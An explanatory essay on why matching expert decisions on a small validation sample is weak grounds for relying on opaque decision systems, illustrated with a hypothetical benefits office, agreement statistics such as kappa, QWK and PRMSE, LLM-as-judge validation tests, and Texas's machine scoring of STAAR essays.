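# Over-trust in opaque decision systems accepted for matching expert decisions on a small sample

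## The argument from expert agreement to reliance

Schools, hospitals, welfare offices and other institutions that decide many similar cases now give some of that work to computer models. A common way to check a model beforehand is to compare its decisions with those human experts have already made on the same cases. If the decisions match often enough, the institution may accept the model, even when nobody there can see how it reaches them.

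In a hypothetical case, a benefits office receives 100,000 claims for housing support a year and has too few caseworkers to read them. A supplier offers a model that takes in a claim and returns "grant" or "refuse". The office tests the model on 3,000 old claims that the supplier didn't use to build it. The model makes the same decision as the caseworker on 2,850 of them, so the office records 95% agreement. It then lets the model decide every claim, and no caseworker looks at a decision before the letter goes out.

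The 3,000 claims are a validation sample, meaning cases that were not used in training and on which someone compares the model's answers with those that count as correct. The answers that count as correct are called reference labels, though they may be wrong. Here they are the caseworkers' old decisions; elsewhere they may come from a single doctor or a panel of teachers. A subgroup is any set of cases that share a feature, such as claimants over eighty, claimants who speak little English, or people who live on seasonal work. No equality law mentions this last group, but a benefits model might handle their claims badly.

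The model is also an opaque system, meaning that its user cannot follow how it gets from input to decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes two ways this happens: the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. Deep learning models, which pass data through many layers of calculation, tend to be opaque in the first way. The difference matters in court, since a judge can order a company to disclose a secret model, but disclosure would not make a complicated one understandable. It matters much less during the test, because in either case the office sees only the claims going in and the decisions coming out. The office has no rule to check against the benefit regulations, as it would with a one-page checklist, so it has to rely almost entirely on the 95% agreement.

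### Over-trust and automation bias

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. It distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The definition needs adjusting for an institution, which has procedures more than attitudes, so the adjusted definition should concern reliance. It should also refer to evidence, because the institution's staff know only how the model performed in a test, not what it can really do. Over-trust by an institution is therefore reliance on a system beyond what the evidence for its reliability supports. By this definition, an institution can over-trust a model that happens to work well.

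Automation bias is a different fault. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, sometimes in the face of contradictory information. A caseworker shows automation bias if she accepts the model's figure despite having a payslip that contradicts it. The manager who approved the model may have read the test report carefully and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Training staff to be more vigilant would not correct that mistake, and the invented office no longer has a caseworker to train.

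The two faults can feed each other. Kahn and colleagues count an organisation's rules and training among the things that make automation bias more or less likely. Much earlier, *Humans and Automation* (1997) had a separate term, automation "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it linked such decisions to later misuse by operators. The UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, shows why the levels need separating. Kahn and colleagues present it as a notable case of automation bias, yet they also quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management, and it is hard to see how inattentive individuals could have produced 736 prosecutions on their own. (Their account mentions no test of the software against experts, so the case illustrates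 institutional over-trust in general and not the inference from expert agreement.)

### The four premises

The office's managers would probably justify accepting the model by saying that it gets the same result as their own caseworkers 95% of the time. This argument leaves out most of its steps. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a paper on educational and psychological testing, Kane asks people who use test scores to write out each step from the test responses to the intended use of the scores, and then to judge whether each step is plausible. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same method to machine learning. On this view, validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test. The same 3,000 claims might support the conclusion that the model agrees with these caseworkers on claims like last year's, but not the conclusion that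 it can be allowed to decide everything from January.

Written out, the office's reasoning runs like this:

1. The agreement statistic means what it seems to mean: 95% agreement shows that the model decides claims much as a caseworker does.
2. Expert decisions are the right standard: to decide as a caseworker would is to decide correctly.
3. The sample holds enough cases from every group that matters.
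4. The model will treat new cases as it treated the cases in the sample.

Therefore the office may rely on the model for all cases.

The conclusion needs every one of these. In a passage that *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes, Kane calls a chain of reasoning "only as strong as its weakest link" and adds that strong evidence for one part does not make up for weakness in another. With a sample of 30,000 claims, the office would learn far more about small groups of claimants, but nothing about whether its caseworkers had been misreading the regulations. Another practical difficulty, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, is that different people often produce the pieces of evidence about AI in separate studies, and somebody assembles them into an argument only later. At the benefits office, managers worked out the agreement figure from labels that caseworkers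 had made a year earlier for another purpose, while the people who know what next year's claimants will look like work in a different department.

An agreement rate of 95% looks less impressive if the caseworkers grant 90% of claims, because a program that grants every claim without reading it will agree with them 90% of the time. The office needs to know how much better the model does than a trivial rule like this, which chance-corrected statistics such as kappa are designed to measure.

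The premise that the experts' decisions are correct can be false even when the model matches all of them. If the caseworkers have been wrongly refusing self-employed claimants because the old form had no box for irregular income, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same, and each wrongful refusal it repeats on the sample will count as a success. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model and the caseworkers share, so the office would need evidence of correctness from outside its own staff, such as appeal results.

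The 150 disagreements may be spread thinly across all sorts of claimants or concentrated in particular groups. If one claim in a hundred comes from a seasonal worker, the sample contains about thirty of them, and the model could get all thirty wrong and still reach 95%. That would mean wrong decisions for about 1,000 people a year. So the office needs to know who is in the sample and how the model did on each group before it can infer much about any group from the overall figure.

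The last premise is that future claims will resemble the sample. The government may change the income threshold, or a factory may close and bring in a kind of claimant who hardly appears in the archive. A caseworker would read the circular about the new threshold, but the model will go on as before unless someone alters it. Because the model is opaque, the office can't work out in advance which changes would make its decisions unreliable. It therefore needs a reason to think that new claims will resemble the sample, and a way to notice when they no longer do.

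### The case for the inference

There is a good case for the office's reasoning. A supervisor there might give a new caseworker a batch of files that colleagues have already decided, compare her decisions with theirs, and let her work alone once they match well enough. The supervisor would not examine the mental processes behind her decisions. If agreement with other experts is what qualifies a human to decide claims, it seems unfair, or at least in need of a reason, to refuse a model that agrees just as well.

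Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea of parity into a statistical procedure for annotation, the labelling of texts and images, which researchers now often give to large language models (LLMs) instead of people. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 examples. Each human is set aside in turn, and that person's labels and the model's are compared with those of the remaining humans. The model's score is the share of examples on which it comes at least as close to the remaining humans' labels as the person does, and the person's score is calculated the same way, so ties count for both. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus ε, an allowance for the greater cost of human work. If the model beats at least half of the humans, after correcting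 for multiple tests, Calderon and colleagues regard the replacement as justified and say researchers can "confidently rely" on its labels. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed.

This is the inference from expert agreement in about its most careful form. It holds humans and machine to one yardstick, it draws the examples at random, and it ends in a yes or a no. It is also open about what it assumes. Calderon and colleagues take the true labels to be unavailable, because careful expert consensus is expensive, and let the annotators' collective answers stand in for them. The test can therefore show that a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. Whether the group is right is a matter it has to leave alone. The cost allowance also means that a model can pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces, which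 may be a sensible bargain for labelling and a harder one to defend to someone whose rent depends on the answer. (They do suggest stricter thresholds where the stakes are high.)

The procedure is already in use. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts internally, compared an LLM with human annotators on 58 samples in one labelling task. The humans agreed with one another rather weakly, with an average kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The LLM's agreement with them averaged 0.44, and it beat all three annotators. In another task, where non-experts labelled 29 samples, the humans and the model all agreed perfectly. The model met the replacement criterion in both tasks, although the humans' weak agreement made it easier to meet in the first.

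A broader defence is that people already trust many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Some writers on medicine go further and say that preferring interpretable AI to more accurate AI may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report and dispute this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. By that standard, the benefits office's use is the hardest kind to defend, because its model works alone.

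Philosophers have developed this defence in more detail. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that the results of a computer simulation deserve trust when a reliable process produced them, even if no one can follow the computation. They discuss four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and compares an algorithm to a microscope. Trust in a microscope draws on the laws of optics used to build it, its user's existing knowledge, and a scientific community that can reject bad observations. This is probably the best philosophical support the office could hope for, but it requires more than the office's agreement on a sample, which is only a piece of validation. Durán also holds that a reliable instrument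 is one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, not merely one with a good track record.

Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to sort some 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the high score came from some real regularity in the photos. Durán nevertheless holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of facial traits, however accurately the network sorts the photos. The labels recorded convictions and wanted notices rather than expert opinions of faces, but the step from a good score to belief in the output is the same. Even while warning readers not to be impressed by the score, Durán misreads it as meaning that the network classified about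 95% of faces correctly, and a busy benefits manager could surely make the same mistake. The figure is an AUC, which measures how often the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" face a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one.

The comparison with the new caseworker also omits the other evidence her supervisor has about her. By the time he checks her files, he knows that she has read the regulations and can explain her decisions, and he can expect her to bring him claims that look strange. The match on the batch of files adds to that evidence, whereas for the opaque model it is nearly all the evidence there is. The same 95% therefore supports less reliance on the model than on the caseworker, though this doesn't show that the model is worse than she is.

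Expert agreement can still justify reliance. Suppose the office had asked appeal judges to correct the labels first, drawn its sample at random from current claims, and added extra cases from the smaller groups. Suppose it had then checked the results for each group, kept a caseworker for any kind of claim that the sample barely contained, and repeated the test whenever the rules changed. Strong agreement could then make it quite reasonable to rely on the model for the remaining claims, without anyone looking inside it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* states that the more general the conclusion, the more conditions must hold and the more evidence it takes to support them. The office based its conclusion about every claim from January onwards on one percentage from last year's files.

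## How agreement with experts is measured

In the hypothetical case, the benefits office's only evidence is the model's 95% agreement with caseworkers. Its first premise is that this agreement means the model decides claims much as a caseworker does. Whether that is true depends on what the office counted as agreement and how well a much simpler program would have done on the same claims.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

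The office used exact agreement, the number of cases on which the program and the caseworkers gave the same answer divided by the total number of cases. If the caseworkers had granted 95% of the claims in the validation sample, a program that grants every claim regardless of its content would have scored 95%.

| | Caseworker granted | Caseworker refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program grants | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
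| Program refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program and the caseworkers agree on 2,850 of 3,000 claims, so exact agreement is 95%, even though the program has identified none of the claims that a caseworker would refuse.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It starts from chance agreement, the rate at which the two sides would match if each kept its own proportion of grants and refusals but dealt them out at random:

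chance agreement = (model's grant rate × caseworkers' grant rate) + (model's refusal rate × caseworkers' refusal rate)

kappa = (exact agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the program, chance agreement is (1 × 0.95) + (0 × 0.05) = 0.95. This equals its exact agreement, so kappa is 0. The next table compares the program with two invented models that do read the claims. All three have 95% exact agreement.

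| | Both grant | Only model grants | Only caseworker grants | Both refuse | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program grants everything; caseworkers grant 95% | 2,850 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Model reads claims; caseworkers grant 95% | 2,775 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0.905 | 0.47 |
| Model reads claims; caseworkers grant 50% | 1,425 | 75 | 75 | 1,425 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Kappa exposes the program, but it can also differ widely between models that disagree with the experts equally often. The two models that read claims each disagree with the caseworkers 150 times, 75 times in each direction, but one has a kappa of 0.47 and the other 0.90. The only difference is how common refusals are. *High Agreement But Low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this effect. When one answer is very common, chance agreement is already high, so a few disagreements take up most of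 the small gap between chance and perfect agreement.

The kappa of 0.47 reflects a real weakness, because that model finds only 75 of the 150 claims that caseworkers refused. But the other model's higher kappa is not enough reason to prefer it, since a claimant with a good claim is safer at the office with the lower kappa. Where caseworkers grant 95% of claims, the model refuses 75 of the 2,850 they granted, or 2.6%. Where they grant half, it refuses 75 of 1,500, or 5%.

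In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement separately for each answer. The score for refusals is twice the number of claims that the model and the caseworkers both refuse, divided by the model's refusals plus the caseworkers' refusals. At the office that grants 95% of claims, the model that reads them scores 50% on refusals and the program scores 0. Both score 97% on grants, so the separate scores would show the office that the two differ on refusals.

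### Quadratic weighted kappa and the standardised mean difference

Teachers mark essays on a scale, and a miss by one point usually matters less than a miss by five. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes this into account. On a scale with k points, each possible pair of scores i and j has a weight of (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)², which is 0 when the scores are equal and 1 when they lie at opposite ends. Then, summing over all pairs of scores,

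QWK = 1 − [sum of (weight × observed share of cases)] ÷ [sum of (weight × share expected by chance)]

The term (k − 1)² cancels. The fraction is then the average squared gap between machine and human scores, divided by the average squared gap that would result from shuffling the machine's scores among the essays.

In a hypothetical example, human raters score 120 essays on a six-point scale and give each score to 20 essays. Three machines also give each score to 20 essays, so the average squared gap between human and machine scores expected by chance is 5.83 for each machine.

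| Machine | Departure from the human score | Exact agreement | Kappa | Average squared gap | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 24 essays, by 1 point | 80% | 0.76 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Far misses | 24 essays, by 5 points | 80% | 0.76 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Always one off | 120 essays, by 1 point | 0% | −0.20 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

Unlike ordinary kappa, QWK penalizes far misses more than near ones. But the machine that is always one point off still has a QWK of 0.83, even though it never gives the human's score. Suppose it swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. If the pass mark lies between 3 and 4, the machine puts all 40 essays that the human scored 3 or 4 on the wrong side of it, so a third of the candidates get the wrong result. A high QWK is therefore weak evidence that a machine can make pass-or-fail decisions, unless someone has also checked agreement at the pass mark.

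Neither kind of kappa shows directly whether a machine is harsher or more generous than the human raters. For that, testing organisations use the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average machine score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the human scores

Some divide by the pooled standard deviation of both sets of scores instead. The example below assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 in every row.

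| Writers | Essays | Human average | Machine average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language | 800 | 3.60 | 3.66 | +0.05 |
| Second-language | 200 | 3.00 | 2.76 | −0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0 |

The machine scores the large group slightly too high and the small group much too low, so the errors cancel and it looks fair overall. The standardized mean difference (SMD) can also be near zero when the machine scores individual essays very badly, because the SMD compares only averages.

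### Thresholds for automated essay scoring

The usual thresholds in educational testing come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. They ask for a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores. Machine–human agreement should also be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, and the SMD should stay within ±0.15 overall and ±0.10 for subgroups. The machine in the last table easily meets the overall SMD limit, but its SMD for second-language writers is twice the subgroup limit.

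*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) restates the rationale for the 0.70 threshold. A correlation of 0.70 means that the machine accounts for about half of the variance in the scores (0.7² = 0.49), and the rest is error. This calculation doesn't justify choosing half as the cutoff. If human and machine scores have the same average and both have a standard deviation of 1.2, a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 points per essay.

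Williamson, Xi and Breyer treat these numbers as only part of an evaluation, which should also examine whether the machine suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores generalise across tasks, and what the consequences are for subgroups. Their guidelines concern machine scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests, so a school system that uses the thresholds to justify replacing its raters is applying them beyond their intended scope.

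Agreement statistics are nevertheless prominent in official evaluations. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for instance, lists exact agreement and QWK among its metrics. In Australia, a technical report from the national assessment programme, NAP, calls the scores of an essay-scoring engine "equivalent" to those of human readers on all ten criteria of the writing rubric. It bases this on QWK, correlation, exact agreement and adjacent agreement, which usually means scores no more than one point apart. (The invented machine that is always one point off would have adjacent agreement of 100%.)

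Casabianca and her co-authors work at ETS, the American testing organisation where Williamson, Xi and Breyer also worked. They report that the 2012 criteria have had wide use, but they see a weakness in QWK itself: the quality of the human ratings limits it. If raters are erratic, even a machine that recognises good essays perfectly will disagree with them often. They therefore examine another statistic, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE), which compares the machine with the "true score", meaning the average that an essay would receive over many human ratings:

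PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine score and true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction. Calculating it requires a sample in which at least some essays have two or more human ratings, and such essays can be scarce. In the English-language test that Casabianca and colleagues analyse, 568 of 11,532 test takers had a second human score.

They mention one test item with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, which would normally be good enough for use, but a PRMSE of only 0.25, which indicates poor prediction. They conclude that rules of thumb for the older statistics don't necessarily apply to PRMSE, for which no accepted threshold existed when they wrote. They also note that a developer can maximise QWK by rescaling the machine's scores to have the same average and spread as the human ones. Rescaling may be proper, but it doesn't change how the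 machine ranks the essays, so part of a high QWK can come from an adjustment that does nothing to distinguish good essays from bad.

### The human–human yardstick

It is reasonable to compare a machine with the agreement between two human raters, since it would be odd to demand a QWK of 0.90 from a machine when trained teachers reach only 0.75 with each other. But the standard falls as the experts disagree more. With a permitted drop of 0.10, a machine needs more than 0.75 when two teachers reach 0.85, but just over 0.45 when they reach only 0.55. The framework of Williamson, Xi and Breyer would still reject a machine at that level because it sets a separate minimum of 0.70. An institution that claims only that its model is "as good as a human" has no such minimum, and could make the model compare better by hiring careless raters.

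Calderon and colleagues, whose alternative annotator test formalises the human–human comparison, warn against this misuse. But they also find that disagreement among annotators usually makes their test harder to pass. When the remaining annotators contradict one another, it is hard to tell whether the model or the excluded person comes closer to them, so the model seldom passes a statistical test. Disagreement thus lowers the standard but also makes the measurement less certain. More examples reduce the uncertainty without raising the standard. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers always to report how well the humans agreed and, where agreement is low, to use more examples and a smaller cost allowance.

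A model can also exceed the agreement rate between humans without being more accurate than they are. Suppose three experts and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are all independent. Any two of the experts agree on 68% of cases. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, because two correct experts outvote one who is wrong. The model therefore matches the majority on about 74% of cases. A report could truthfully state that the model agreed with the experts more than they agreed with one another, though it is just as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison measures both the model and an individual human against the same people, as the alternative annotator test does.

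### Language models as essay raters

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in 38 of the studies, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in another 22. The remaining five used other measures. Most of the QWK values were above 0.30, but many fell below the 0.70 threshold. The team did not calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results too differently. They concluded that the evidence does not settle whether agreement is high enough to justify using the models.

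The spread within a study could be nearly as large. One study in the collection found QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the prompt, and the set of essays. A school that reads that language models agree well with teachers therefore learns little about the particular model and prompt it is about to buy.

Li and colleagues suggest four causes. First, the essays and writers differ, from primary pupils to undergraduates and across several languages. Second, the models, prompts and scoring rubrics differ. Third, the statistics are not interchangeable, and some researchers report only their best result while others give an average or a full range. Fourth, the human scores may be poor, in which case low agreement is partly the raters' fault. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and sample essays, and on standard research datasets than on small sets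 of classroom writing. These are patterns across studies, and no experiment in the synthesis isolated them. The lower agreement on classroom writing ought to worry schools, since that is presumably what most of them want to score.

The models in the synthesis are now old. GPT-4 appears in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, and GPT-4 usually did better. Newer models may well agree with teachers more closely, but a better model would address only one of the four causes.

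### Validating language models as graders

Researchers and companies use large language models to grade material such as summaries, medical images and the answers of other language models. They usually check the model by having people label a few hundred items or fewer and comparing the two sets of labels, then let the model grade the rest.

The alternative annotator test lets a model do somewhat worse than the person it would replace, and allows a larger gap for people with more expertise. Calderon and colleagues set this cost allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because replacing an expert saves more money. The test is therefore most lenient where the institution gives up the most expertise. Results also varied within a task in ways that a single overall pass would have hidden. On images of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on colour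 features, but the models struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border.

The original test works best when the same people label every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that removes that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, which can come from anyone. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, picks three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares agreement among the labels before and after the swap. The model passes if, in about 95% of these draws, the swap lowers agreement by less than a set margin. By default, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, so on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it is 0.01 when human agreement is 0.90 and 0.08 when human agreement is 0.20.

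Comparing a model's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another is a weak test when the humans agree little. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it began to pass below that level. They recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and they state that it cannot detect errors that the model shares with its human annotators.

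They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With one standard way of prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). When each model could use whichever prompt suited it best, the figure rose to 47%, though some of the increase may be luck, because each extra prompt is another chance to pass. Models that passed often needed only about 100 items to do so. One dataset, of everyday photographs, had independent correct labels. On that dataset, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can work when humans are mostly right (their accuracy was 94%), but weaker evidence about tasks such as judging whether an answer is persuasive, where no such labels exist.

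A system can also pass a test against a mixed group of raters and still disagree with some of them, because an average can hide subgroups of raters just as it hides subgroups of cases. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled. Omar and colleagues then ran the test separately for 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race, and three of the four models failed with Latinx raters.

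In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used a Gemini model to grade 8,830 chatbot responses for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. Five people rated 73 of the responses, giving 236 annotations. On a yes-or-no verdict, the model agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.78. The humans agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.58, or 0.52 if the average includes a pair of raters it originally left out. A careless reader could conclude from these figures that the model grades better than people do.

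Part of the difference may arise because the model was compared with a consensus, while the humans were compared with one another in pairs. Exact agreement was 95.89%, but only nine of the 73 responses were positive by the human consensus, and the model missed three of them. With so few positives, one more miss would have lowered kappa to 0.69, and one fewer would have raised it to 0.86. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The raters were also not independent, since one was Keough himself and three were members of his family. He discloses all this, treats the human ratings as a consistency check, and withdraws an earlier figure of 0.71 for agreement among the humans because he could not reproduce it.

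The kappa of 0.78 also applies only to the verdict. The model graded severity on a scale from 1 to 5 as well. For severity, the humans' average kappa with one another was 0.21, and the correlation between the model's scores and the average human rating was 0.23. Keough warns readers not to take the agreement on verdicts as support for the severity scores. Relying on those scores would require a separate validation, with raters who could first agree on what a 3 or a 4 means.

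## Machine scoring of school essays in Texas

Texas tests its students from third grade to high school with the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). In 2023 the state redesigned the test to include fewer multiple-choice questions and six to seven times as many questions that need a written answer. A computer program has scored most of the written answers since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the test, has published detailed figures on how often the program agrees with human scorers. The agency also checked several things that the hypothetical benefits office neglected, so Texas is a fair test of whether agreement with experts is a good reason to trust a system.

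The agency made the change to save money. In spring 2024 The Texas Tribune reported that the change was expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year and cut the number of temporary scorers from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. Two years later the agency gave The Austin Chronicle different figures: almost 10,000 fewer scorers than the roughly 15,000 used in 2023, and a net saving of about $9.8 million. Reaching a minimum score is a common way for high school students to meet one of the graduation requirements. The scores also count toward each school's state rating from A to F, and after five failing grades in a row the state must close the school or put an appointed board in charge.

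### The engine and its first test

The program, which the Texas Education Agency calls an automated scoring engine, belongs to the testing company Cambium Assessment. According to *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the agency's technical report on the reading and writing questions, the program measures features of meaning and features of writing quality, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety.

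The engine scores an essay by predicting the scores two human raters would give. Each rater gives up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for the conventions of written English, and the student receives the sum of both raters' scores, up to 10 points. For both ideas and conventions, one model learns to predict the first rater's score and another the second rater's. Each model gives a probability for every possible score. The engine uses these to calculate the probability of each sum and awards the most probable one. For short answers, which are worth 1 or 2 points, both models learn from the final human score, and a logistic regression combines their outputs.

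The agency objects to calling the engine AI, saying it is nothing like ChatGPT. But Lori Rapp, superintendent of the Lewisville district, told The Texas Tribune that districts had not had a detailed enough look at how the programming works. The engine is opaque to them, and their main reason to accept its scores is its agreement with human scorers.

The agency says it trains the engine on 3,000 human-scored responses. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024), a guide from the regional school service centre ESC Region 13, gives this as the approximate number for each question. Cambium uses 70% of the responses to train the models, 15% to tune how they combine, and 15% to validate the result. With 3,000 responses, the validation sample is about 450. This is enough to estimate overall agreement to within a few percentage points, but a group that makes up 1% of students would contribute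 only four or five answers. Cambium also uses the validation sample to fit the part of the engine that estimates confidence, so the sample isn't independent evidence about that part.

Before relying on the engine, the agency had it rescore the spring 2023 test after humans had scored every answer. ESC Region 13 reports that the engine matched the human score at least as often as two humans matched each other. The trial included separate analyses for boys, girls, and Black, Latino and White students. According to *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024), a Texas Education Agency letter to school districts, the agency reviewed the results before machine scoring began in December 2023.

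To be accepted, the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another and produce a similar spread of scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). In a passage quoted by the Hays Free Press, the agency wrote that it expected the results of the 2023 trial to generalise. The benefits office made the same assumption about next year's claims without testing it, whereas Texas continued to test it during live scoring.

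### Live scoring in spring 2024

In spring 2024 students gave 9,690,388 answers to 24 questions, eight of them essays. The engine scored every answer, and the agency sorted them in this order:

1. Fixed rules gave zero to answers that were blank, refused the question, had too few words, repeated the same text, or were mainly in Spanish. For essays, the rules also gave zero for copying 80% of the text from the test itself. No human read any of these.
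2. Human scorers read a random sample of about 10%.
3. Expert scorers read answers with odd features, such as many words that were absent from the training data.
4. Human scorers read answers for which the engine's confidence fell in the lowest tenth.

The human scorers did not see the engine's score, and theirs became final. Humans ended up scoring 28.2% of the answers and the engine alone 71.8%. (The agency's introduction puts the engine's share at 72.2%, which would bring the total to more than 100%.)

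The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model, which uses the pattern of probabilities that the engine produced for an answer to predict whether the engine's score will match the human one. The prediction seems useful. The engine and the humans gave the same score on 87.1% of short answers in the random sample, but on only 72.5% of low-confidence short answers. For conventions in the tenth-grade essay, QWK fell from 0.82 to 0.38. Pairs of humans also agreed less on low-confidence short answers, 78.9% of the time against 84.8%, which fits the agency's explanation that many of these answers lie on the border between two scores.

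Sending low-confidence answers to humans therefore replaced many of the engine's worst scores before they counted. The agreement figures for the random sample slightly understate how well the engine did on the answers it scored alone, because the sample included some answers that would otherwise have gone to a human for low confidence. Without them, exact agreement on short answers would be roughly 90%.

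But this kind of routing works only when the engine's confidence is low. If the engine has learned to mark down a rare but legitimate style of writing, both of its models may give the low score a high probability. A human will then see the answer only if it is in the random sample, and even there the mistake will be hard to notice unless someone reports results for that style separately.

Cambium first trained the scoring engine on field-test answers from 2022 and 2023. Students took the test between 7 and 19 April 2024. A few days after testing closed, Cambium retrained every model on answers from the random sample that humans had finished scoring, then used the new models to rescore everything and produce the final scores. The agency wanted the scores to reflect how students wrote and how raters judged their answers that spring. Retraining was a sensible precaution because it replaced an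 assumption about the new answers with some evidence about them.

The retraining data had two weaknesses. The data came from the first wave of human-scored answers, and students who test early, or whose answers humans score early, may differ from the rest. The Florida Department of Education, in slides on monitoring automated scoring, calls a sample of the first answers to arrive "not representative". A footnote in the Texas Education Agency's report also discloses that the data consisted mainly of answers on which two human raters had agreed. Such answers are presumably easier to score. The amount of data varied by question. One ninth-grade question had 23,129 answers for retraining and testing, while the tenth-grade essay had 2,515, of which Cambium set aside 376 for the test.

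### Agreement with human scorers

For short answers, the agency applied Williamson, Xi and Breyer's limits on the SMD and on how far QWK may fall below human agreement. It also required exact agreement between the engine and humans to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two humans. An essay's reported score is the sum of two raters' scores, so there is no second human total to compare it with. For essays, the agency therefore used the usual minimum QWK of 0.70 and the same SMD limit. All 24 questions met these criteria on the full random sample of 917,312 answers.

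| Score | Average exact agreement, two humans | Average exact agreement, engine and humans | QWK, engine and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 0–1 | 93.9% | 95.7% | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Short answers, 0–2 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Essays, conventions, 0–4 | none | 57.9% | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Essays, ideas, 0–6 | none | 53.8% | 0.86 to 0.92 |

Each row covers eight questions. The engine agreed with the humans' final score more often than two humans agreed with each other, but the comparison slightly favours the engine. When two readers of a short answer disagreed, an expert settled the score. The agency compared the engine's scores with these final scores, but it compared the readers' scores with each other as they stood before the expert stepped in.

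The essays have the lowest exact agreement in the table but some of the highest values of QWK, which penalises near misses only lightly. Most disagreements were by a single point, but when scoring ideas, the engine and the humans differed by two or more points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade. A point or two can decide whether a student waiting to graduate passes, but none of the tables shows agreement at the passing score.

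The engine could also pass more easily on questions where human scorers often disagreed. On one fourth-grade reading question, two humans gave the same score only 67.9% of the time. The engine matched the final human score 72.4% of the time and passed comfortably, although it was different on more than a quarter of the answers.

Combining two models can also hide errors. For conventions in the seventh-grade essay, one model scored well above the second human rater, by an SMD of 0.23, while the other scored slightly below the first rater. Their combined score was off by only 0.07. This does not harm students, because they receive only the combined score.

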